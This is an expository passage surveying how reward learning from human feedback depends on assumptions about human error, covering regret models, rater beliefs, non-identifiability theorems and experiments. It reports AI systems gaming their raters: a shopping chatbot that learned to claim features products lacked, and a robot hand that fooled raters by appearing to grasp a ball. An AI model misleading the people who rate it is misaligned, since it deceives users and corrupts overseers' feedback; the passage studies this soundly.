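If people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by total reward, the number it learns as an action's reward actually measures how far that action falls short of the best one available. The best action in each situation scores zero and every other action scores less, so a system that maximizes these scores still behaves correctly. This may explain why RLHF works as well as it does even though its human model fits people poorly.

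With limited data, the scores of the best actions drift away from zero. The system may never finish its task if going round in a circle earns a positive total, and it may finish too soon if every circle earns a negative one. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, and they conclude that the wrong assumption is usually not ruinous. They tested this on small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences, so the result covers the effect of this one error, not the full range of errors that people make.

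Under the regret model, raters are still assumed to compare a clip with perfect behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that raters also consider what the system is capable of. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route only if the driver is good enough. Two raters who want the same thing may therefore choose different routes because they disagree about how well the system drives.

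To test this, the researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people in each group, out of 259 recruited, and used only the answers in which they reported extreme confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system affect labels, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

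Dandekar and colleagues also calculate how much such beliefs can reduce performance. If a rater misjudges an action's value by δ because of a wrong belief about the system, and the labels contain no random errors, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100 times δ. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, a system that acted at random half the time earned an average of −7.4 when labels were based on its true ability and −10.9 when they were based on the belief that it acted at random only 10% of the time. Accurate beliefs didn't always give the best result. A system that did act at random 10% of the time earned 3.1 from labels based on the belief that it was perfect and 1.5 from labels based on its true ability.

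A more serious departure from the human model occurs when the system controls what raters know, as in Lang and colleagues' theoretical work on hidden errors. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem with real people, in which raters judge advice before they learn its consequences.

The researchers trained one shopping chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation, and another on judgements made after a simulation had shown some of the consequences. A language model supplied the judgements in both cases. 200 people then shopped with one of the two chatbots. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second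 rating.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating (out of 5) | True value to the shopper | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The true value was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. On the first rating, the two chatbots looked the same. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, that rating did not correlate significantly with the true value. This chatbot had learned to claim features that products didn't have.

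This experiment is unusually informative because the researchers assigned each shopper's goal and could check the ratings against it. The first ratings reflected expectations the chatbot had created, rather than varying randomly around the truth as the Boltzmann model assumes. Liang and colleagues tested a simple shopping task with prepared replies, so the size of the effect may differ in other uses.

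The result also makes the designer's task harder than the flattery example suggests. In that example the bias was fixed at 2, but when a system can influence what raters believe, the bias depends on the system's behaviour, which training changes. A human model that designers fitted to ratings of an early version may therefore be wrong for the version they release.

### Is it better to write the model down?

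Defenders of the approach can reply that every method of learning from people assumes a human model. Imitation learning assumes that whatever people do is worth copying. RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and as Knox and colleagues note, its training objective isn't fully defined until someone chooses a model of how preferences arise. RLHF is no safer if its developers make such an assumption without discussing it.

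Researchers can also compare an explicit model with human choices and replace it if it fits badly, as Knox and colleagues did with total reward. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a system can sometimes infer an irrational person's goals better than a perfectly rational person's, provided it knows what kind of irrationality she has.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks ordinary RLHF avoids the problem. But it doesn't show that designers can write a good enough model, and it doesn't address the fact that a wrong model can do more damage in an assistance game, where the system may also use it to dismiss the user's objections as mistakes.

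Comparing a model's predictions with human choices also may not show what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. His behavior across a wide range of situations matches the predictions of both a model in which he values smoking and one in which he is addicted and wishes he weren't. People use what they know about addiction to choose between these explanations, but that knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

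Designers who can't choose between human models can give the system more than one. Suppose they think it equally likely that the user has no bias and that she has a bias of 2 towards flattery. After the ten labels, the system puts the probability that she wants flattery at about 50%. This reflects the designers' uncertainty much better than 98% or 3% would, and it gives the system a reason to ask her or to let her decide.

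A thousand more labels in the same proportion would leave the probability that the user wants flattery at 50%. An unbiased user who wants flattery and a biased user who wants accuracy both pick the flattering answer 73% of the time, so more of these comparisons cannot help distinguish the two. If the designers had instead been 90% sure that the user was unbiased, the system would have ended up about 90% sure that she wanted flattery.

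## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

The unbiased user who wants flattery and the biased user who wants accuracy are an example of non-identifiability, which means that different preferences fit all possible data of a given kind equally well. Some ambiguities like this are harmless, and others disappear when a system observes people in more situations. The ambiguity between values and biases is harder to resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's behaviour rules out no preferences unless we make assumptions about how people err.

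### Which ambiguities matter

Some reward functions differ only in how they are written. Adding ten points to every outcome or doubling every value doesn't change what a perfectly rational person chooses, and a system that maximizes the new numbers behaves just like one that maximizes the old ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial.

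Amin and Singh contrast it with experimental unidentifiability, which arises when a system hasn't seen a person in enough different situations. Suppose a woman walks to work through a park, which is also the shortest route. She may like the park, or she may just want to arrive early. If roadworks make the park the longer route and she still takes it, the system can conclude that she likes the park. A learner that can choose the environments needs only a few. To learn a reward over d states to within an error of ε, their method needs a number of environments that grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds just a few more.

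This works if the person acts optimally. If the woman might walk through the park out of habit, her detour no longer shows that she likes the park. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a separate kind of unidentifiability, which arises when nobody knows how irrational the person is. Observing her in more environments may not resolve it, because a new mistake can explain whatever she does in each one.

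### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. A reward R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns that reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. Her policy, π, is the action she would take in every possible situation. A planner and a reward fit her if

p(R) = π.

The system knows the whole of π, like Christiano's imaginary system with its complete table, so watching her for longer teaches it nothing.

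The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Observing π therefore cannot rule out any reward. It also reveals little about the planner, since any planner that can produce π does so for some reward.

A planner that ignores its reward is a strange model of a person, but it isn't the only one that causes trouble. Suppose a user picks a flattering answer over an accurate one. At least three explanations fit this label:

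| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | She picks the answer she values more | Flattery |
| Neither answer in particular | She picks flattery out of habit | Either answer |
| Accuracy | She picks the answer she values less | Accuracy |

Allowing for random errors doesn't help separate values from biases. In the earlier example, the log-odds of picking flattery were β times the difference in reward, plus a bias b. They equal 1 for a user who values flattery by one unit more, with a β of 1 and no bias. They also equal 1 for a user who values the answers equally and has a bias of 1, and for a user who values accuracy by one unit more, with no bias and a β of −1, so that she tends to pick what is worse for her. All three users pick flattery 73% of the time, so no number of labels would change the relative odds of the three explanations.

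Nobody seriously thinks that people tend to choose what they like least. But a designer who excludes that possibility is making an assumption about the planner, and the labels did not supply it. Bayes's rule shows where the assumption enters. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. P(p) is a prior over the ways people might turn wants into actions, and without it the probability on the left is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from facts about what is.

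Asking the user what she wants doesn't avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says she wants accuracy, her answer is an honest report under one planner and comes from a wish to sound serious under another. Taking people at their word is usually reasonable, but it is also an assumption about the planner.

The same freedom makes manipulation hard to recognize. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can change how a person behaves, as a manipulative advertisement does. If a person buys a product after seeing the advertisement, she may be acting rationally on a desire for it, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement without changing her preferences. Both accounts correctly predict what she does with and without the advertisement. A system that uses the first account will treat its own manipulation as serving her well. This is a risk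 for systems like the shopping chatbot that learned to claim features its products didn't have.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

When every reward remains possible, a system can't make itself safe by choosing its actions carefully. Its regret is how much less value it produces than it could have if it had known the true reward. Whatever the system does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could have under any reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people whose planner is unknown.

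The proof pairs each reward with its mirror image. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the system acts for t steps. Under reward R, let the best possible total be M, the worst m, and the system's own total G. Under the mirror reward, 1 − R, the system's total is t − G and the best possible is t − m. Its regret is therefore

- M − G under R
- G − m under the mirror reward.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the theorem. The system can't tell from its observations which of the two rewards is the true one, because if every corruption is possible, some corruption makes the mirror reward produce exactly the same signal.

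For the user in the table, suppose the answer she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. A system that gives the flattering answer with probability x has an expected regret of 1 − x if she wants flattery and x if she wants accuracy. Choosing by coin toss minimises the worst-case expected regret, which is then one half.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot that receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited its sensor. If the robot bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the cake reward is the faulty one and the shower reward is correct. They say the result isn't surprising, since allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. The result is a worst-case bound, so it shows that designers have to assume something, but not that the worst case is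 likely.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, but this doesn't matter in practice because both give the same predictions.

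With preferences, it matters which explanation of a behaviour a system chooses, because two explanations can call for very different help. A reader of the essay gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. A system might conclude that she would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it. It might also conclude that a person who refuses heroin really wants it, because she would behave as if she did after trying it, and that refusing is her mistake. Both conclusions fit everything people do, given suitable accounts of human irrationality.

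The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner–reward pair. The system could start with a prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. The aim is to pick out a pair that agrees with human judgement about what people want and where they go wrong.

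Armstrong and Mindermann show that some useless pairs are also very simple. Three of them extend the explanations in the table to everything a person does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- She gains a point whenever she does what π prescribes, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point whenever she does what π prescribes, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

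All three fit her behaviour perfectly. A system that adopted the second would treat every habit, including smoking and putting off work, as exactly what she wants.

These pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program for any pair that fits. Running that program's planner on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three pairs above. Each is therefore at most a constant c longer than the shortest pair that fits, so a sensible pair can't be much simpler than they are.

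A designer could exclude these three pairs by hand, but every sensible pair also has an opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The negated pair fits the behaviour equally well, and its program needs only two extra minus signs. A system that chose it would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

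Both results are proved, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair needs an enormously long program. This wouldn't help identify the sensible pair, because the inventor would already have to know which one it is. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the steps used in the proofs add no more than c to a program's length. These steps include running a planner on a reward, building a simple pair around a policy, and negating both parts of a pair. Ordinary programming languages should meet this condition, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop.

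The size of c matters more than the phrase "similar complexity" suggests. Under a prior that halves with each bit, if the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than its negation, it would be about a million times more probable. The theorem doesn't show which of the two is shorter, because negating the negated pair gives back the original. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer of the paper objected that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper bound. The final version still relies on intuition to decide what counts as a small c.

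Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. A measure that also penalizes slow programs still favours the person who wants nothing, because her planner takes no longer to run than π. Penalizing only the reward's complexity favours an empty reward, and penalizing only the planner's complexity favours a person who always takes the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three useless pairs, but they expect that a mixture would still meet the requirement, such as one useless pair for half of all situations and another for the rest. They only sketch the proof about running time and argue informally for the point about mixtures.

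### The step that remains unproved

These proofs place the useless pairs close to the minimum complexity, but they don't show where the sensible pair lies. If it were the simplest, we could find it by choosing the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is noticeably more complex than the minimum. They call this Conjecture 9 and argue for it without proving it. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

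They argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Even someone who could predict everything a person would do would have to settle these disagreements before separating her values from her biases. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for doing this.

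A sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest explanation, because human behaviour is also complicated. If people's brains contain something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for π might work by running the sensible pair. The useless pairs, which are built from π, would then be slightly longer.

The best answer to this objection is that a sensible pair, unlike π, also determines how large a person's mistake is in every situation. Unless a short program can calculate those mistakes from π, the sensible pair needs extra bits to specify them. Nobody has found such a program, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has ever had a complete record of a person's behaviour. One NIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified in the submitted version, then found the explanation convincing after reading the reply. The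 conjecture that no such program exists is plausible, but the claim that simplicity would select the wrong preferences depends on it.

### Raters with limited attention

Planners that ignore or reverse a person's wishes can make the theorem seem remote from real labels. But a similar ambiguity affects quite ordinary raters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who want the better answer but have limited time and energy to find out which one it is. The log-odds that such a rater picks the first of two answers are

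ℓ = η + βΔ.

Δ is how much better the first answer would seem to the rater if they weighed all the relevant information, so it is close to the idealized preferences described earlier. β, which is never negative, measures how much attention the rater gives that difference. The default, η, is the influence of other things, such as an answer's position or format. The flattery example used the same formula, but here β and η can vary between pairs of answers. The formula is based on an economic theory in which people ration their attention because it takes effort. Xing treats it as a plausible simplification and doesn't derive it fully from the theory.

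In this model, a nearly even vote has two possible explanations. With a β of 1 and a Δ of 0.2, about 55% of raters pick the better answer because the two are almost equally good. With a β of 0.05 and a Δ of 4, about 55% still pick the better answer, but the other is much worse and few raters have noticed. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. The second case is more dangerous because the worse answer can be fluent and subtly misleading.

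Xing proves that comparisons can't separate value, attention and defaults. Suppose the system knows ℓ exactly for every pair. Choose any values v₁ and v₂ for the two answers and any level of attention, and set

η = ℓ − β(v₁ − v₂).

Substituting this back into the formula gives ℓ, so the chosen values fit the data perfectly. For example, if 70% of labels favour flattery, ℓ is about 0.85. A user who values accuracy three units more than flattery fits those labels if β is 0.5 and her default towards flattery is 2.35.

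The proof gives every pair of answers its own default, so there are as many unknown defaults as observed vote shares. If designers could rule out defaults altogether, they would know that the majority in each pair favoured the better answer. They still wouldn't know how much better it was, because a small difference between answers judged with close attention can produce the same vote share as a large difference judged with little attention.

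Uneven attention can even make a reward model rank answers wrongly when every majority is right. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. In one of Xing's examples, the votes are approximately these:

| Comparison | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

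If each pair receives 100 votes, A wins 120 in total and B wins 128 (40 against A and 88 against C). The Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins when every pair has the same number of votes. It gives B a reward of about 1.11 and A about 0.98, so a system trained on these rewards would prefer B. More votes in the same proportions would not change this.

Designers can detect this particular problem because the Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds for A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. In the example, the log-odds for A over C are 0.4 and the sum is 2.4, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

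Xing looked for mismatches like this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models and excluded ties. Mismatches accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise (p = 0.008). A single score for each model therefore cannot fully explain the votes, although the misfit is small. The result weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that limited attention is the cause.

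A biased dataset can also pass the test. If raters give the same bonus to every answer in a familiar format, the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the learned reward includes the bonus.

Xing also examined whether other measurements carry information that labels lack. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. Some participants were six times as sensitive to it as others. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer,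 but they may have looked at it longer because they already favoured it.

This is good evidence that response times contain information that choices leave out. But judging angles is different from judging what one values, and the task had no hidden flaws like those in a misleading answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether response times can distinguish a pair of equally good answers from a pair with an important difference that raters missed.

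### Preferences about a whole rule

Pairwise comparisons can also fail to reveal the preferences of someone who makes no mistakes. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who care about how a decision rule works across many cases. For example, someone may want a rule to share benefits fairly, and no single case can show whether it does.

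In their example, a rule hands out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to either of two people. Suppose one of them is the rater's relative and the other is a stranger. The rater mainly wants each person to get one good, but she also has a slight wish to favour her relative. If fairness has a weight of 90% and family 10%, the possible rules have these values for her:

| Who gets the goods | Fairness | Family | Total value |
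|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When she is asked who should get the first good, fairness favours whichever person won't get the second, but she isn't told who that is. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, her wish for fairness cancels out, and her slight preference for her relative decides her answer. The same happens when she is asked about the second good. The system concludes that she cares only about family and gives her relative both goods, which is worth 0.10 to her, when sharing would have been worth 0.95.

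Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels exactly in this way on every question, its weight could be anything from zero to just below one without changing the pattern of her answers, apart from how noisy they seem. Knowing in advance that she might care about fairness doesn't help the system find the weight, and neither do more comparisons of the same kind.

The theorem requires exact cancellation and assumes the rater treats all possible decisions in the other cases alike. Real raters may have expectations about those cases, so their answers would contain some information about fairness. But a system that treats each case as independent can still misinterpret those answers. Suppose the rater wants her relative to get 55% of the goods and a stranger 45%. With only two goods, the closest possible split is one each, but giving both to the stranger would miss her target by more than giving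 both to her relative. If she averages over the possible decisions about the other good, she will therefore favour her relative in both comparisons, and the system will again give the relative everything.

This ambiguity comes from the form of the question, not from irrationality, so asking about both goods together would remove it. Flanigan and Si use simple allocation tasks, but they argue that the result is relevant wherever comparisons are used as evidence of human values, including in training language models. For instance, a user who wants a chatbot to recommend a wide range of newspapers over time can't express this by choosing between two single recommendations.

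### What the theorems leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems cover a system that is given a person's behaviour and assumes nothing about her planner, or only that the explanation of her behaviour is simple. Such a system can still predict what she will do. The theorems don't show that people lack preferences, or that a system with a good model of how people choose couldn't learn those preferences.

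Behaviour alone rules out no rewards, but with the right assumptions it can identify a single one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a result that econometricians proved in 2002. Suppose a person is Boltzmann-rational, and the system knows her β, her discount factor and how her actions change the world. Her behaviour then determines her reward except for the additions, described earlier, that cancel out over a whole path and don't affect her choices. If the system also knows the reward for one action in every situation, her behaviour determines the rest. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the known quantity was the cost of a new engine. However, a slightly wrong model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

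The theorems also apply only to what a person does, not to how she decides to do it. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She stays in the hand. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will.

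Looking at the procedure Alice follows could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and stay in if it was below one half. This works only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, which is much harder in a brain than in a short program with labelled variables.

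To find out what Alice wants, most people would watch her play other games, especially ones in which she knew Bob's cards. They would often agree on the answer, even though the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

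## What extra assumptions and data can separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann's hope depends on finding assumptions about human error that most people would accept, and data that let a system build on them. Researchers have tried several additions, including lists of known biases and experiments on the person. Each lets a system infer something it couldn't infer from behaviour alone, but each also relies on a decision about which parts of a person's behaviour count as mistakes.

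### Naming the biases

The most direct addition is a list of specific biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model of planning that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The system infers the person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the same behaviour.

In this model, a reward that is d steps away is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a woman is deciding between a doughnut, worth 6 to her, and a meal at a vegetarian café. The nearest doughnut shop is two steps away. The café is five steps away in another direction, and the route there passes a second branch of the doughnut shop after three steps. She sets off towards the café but goes into the second branch when she reaches it.

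Her route makes no sense unless she was tempted. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the meal, she should have kept walking. If she discounts delayed rewards, the route limits how much she can value the meal. When she sets out, the nearer doughnut is worth 6/3 = 2 to her and the meal is worth a sixth of its full value, so she heads for the café only if the meal's full value is more than 12. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth its full 6 and the meal, two steps further on, is worth a third of its full value, so she gives in only if that value is less than 18. Although she ate the doughnut, the system can infer that she values the meal two to three times as much.

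Evans and colleagues also gave their system three walks by one person, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The system inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so her choice reveals her preference.

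The doughnut model relies on the value judgement that the undiscounted values are what the woman really wants and that the extra pull of a nearby doughnut is a flaw. The walks don't establish this, and Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what their imaginary walkers wanted.

### A test with known instructions

Language models make it possible to get closer to such a record, because a prompt can tell a model what to value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play three games with a scripted partner. In one game, the players drew on a shared resource that could run out. The researchers wrote 23 sets of instructions, each with known target weights for money, the partner's share of it, equality and the environment. They then estimated these weights from the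 models' choices, along with five possible features of imperfect decision-making: inconsistency, discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating or avoiding the previous move, and occasionally choosing at random.

The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations to the targets between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Agents instructed to care only about reducing inequality received an average weight of 0.98 on it, against a target of 1. Intermediate priorities were harder to tell apart, since target weights of one third and one half on money produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Agents instructed to care only about the environment received a weight of 0.99 on it in one game and 0.42 in another.

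Abels and colleagues' full model, which estimated both preferences and decision flaws, predicted new choices better than two partial versions. One assumed near-perfect planning and estimated only the preferences. The other fixed the preferences at their targets and estimated only the flaws.

That last result has two possible explanations. The agents may not have adopted the instructed priorities exactly, in which case the estimates are closer to the truth than the targets are. Or the estimated preferences may partly reflect a flaw that was missing from the list. For example, an agent might contribute little to a shared fund because it is indifferent to its partner or because it fails to look ahead. Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method recovers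 broad priorities, but much weaker evidence that it correctly separates values from flaws.

The researchers also decided part of the division between values and biases themselves. Their model treats a habit of repeating moves as a flaw and a taste for inequality as a preference, and its priors favour explanations in which the agent plans well. Someone who saw value in sticking to past decisions would have classified that habit differently.

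### Learning how a person plans

A list of biases can also omit the one that explains a person's behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

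Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. One way is to observe people on tasks where their goal is known.

The flattery example, with its reliability β and bias b, shows why known goals help. Suppose an experimenter pays her in some tasks to pick the accurate answer and in others to pick the flattering one, and that each payment makes the right answer worth one unit more. She picks flattery 73% of the time in the first kind of task and 95% in the second. In log-odds, this gives

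−β + b = 1 and β + b = 3.

So b is 2 and β is 1. With these numbers, the ten labels from her own unpaid choices leave only a 3% probability that she wants flattery. Without the known goals, no number of unpaid choices could settle this question. The result assumes that she makes the same mistakes when nobody is paying her.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping. A neural network learned to predict behaviour from a map and a reward. The researchers then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward for a new map until the predictions matched the person's behaviour there. They scored each method by the true reward a perfect planner would earn when planning for the inferred reward.

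| What the system used | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| 7,000 tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| No known goals, but a planner that started out rational and then adapted | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption of Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption of optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| No known goals and no rational starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility theorem in practice. That system learned the planner and reward together with nothing to constrain them, and it was the best at predicting what people would do. For a perfectly rational person on new maps, it predicted 72% of actions, while no other method exceeded 64%. But its inferred rewards were nearly useless, so a developer who chose between these systems by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

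The gains from learning the planner were less impressive than they look in the table, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed near-rational behaviour. The exact planner beat both learning methods for people who made no random errors, even if they were biased, because most of them still ended up at the best square. Its score fell to about 9% for some people who did make random errors. The researchers concluded that systems would need to combine learning with known facts about human bias, at least until learned planners improved.

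Both successful methods depend on a judgement about people. The method with known goals needs someone to say what the goals were, and it assumes that people plan the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different domains. The method that starts near rationality assumes that people mostly get what they want, which rules out the reversed preferences of the previous section by assumption, without evidence against them.

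### How economists fix one side

Economists have dealt with the same problem for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields and count what each has to infer. If a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, her behaviour supplies ten independent numbers, but there are 211 to infer for her rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists usually fix some of these and estimate the rest.

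A server in professional tennis wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues could fix the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. With some further restrictions on the form of servers' beliefs, they could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve changed their chances. Hardly anyone would dispute this reward, because the rules of tennis define winning, but no such rules define a good outcome for a person asking a chatbot whether to change careers.

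More often, economists fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that what people expect matches the actual probabilities, and then estimate the rewards. Under this assumption, the effects of any false belief are mistaken for preferences. If a man buys lottery tickets because he greatly overestimates his chance of winning, anyone who assumes he knows the correct odds has to conclude that he likes playing despite the expected loss.

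Even with beliefs fixed, economists need to know the reward for one action in every situation, like the cost of a new bus engine in the study mentioned earlier. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and the error may appear only when circumstances change and the predictions fail. They note that observing people in two sufficiently different environments can replace the assumption. That result still relies on the standard account of how people choose, so it doesn't help with an unknown bias.

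### Modelling what raters believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from false beliefs, whereas the economists' standard approach assumes that beliefs are accurate. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. Ordinary RLHF attributes their approval to what the hand actually did. With information about what the raters thought they saw, the system could attribute their approval to grasping instead.

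Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features and assume that its value to the rater is the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. The rater's feedback follows the same formula, but uses the strengths she believes are present rather than the true ones. A system that knows both sets of strengths can infer each feature's worth from the feedback, then use the true strengths to calculate the behaviour's actual value to her.

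Suppose the features are grasping the ball and moving smoothly. A rater sees a clip in which the hand seems to do both, and gives it 5. This rating shows only that the two features are worth 5 together. In another clip the hand seems to grasp the ball jerkily, and she gives it 4. Grasping is therefore worth 4 and smoothness 1. If the hand in the first clip actually moved smoothly but never touched the ball, that clip was worth 1 to her, not the 5 she gave it.

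From the first clip alone, the system couldn't have worked out the value of a smooth movement without a grasp. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features that raters believe they saw are varied enough to account for every combination that can actually occur. Because this condition concerns the raters' beliefs, they can be wrong about every clip and still reveal their preferences, as long as the system has an accurate model of their errors.

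The basic theory assumes we know everything about the rater except how much each feature is worth to them. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a list of the features people use, so they allow a less exact model of the rater's beliefs. The model can be inexact if it is flexible enough to represent every pair of preferences and feedback that the true model allows, and still varied enough to remove the ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large language model's internal representations. This part of the paper is a proposal and includes no experiment.

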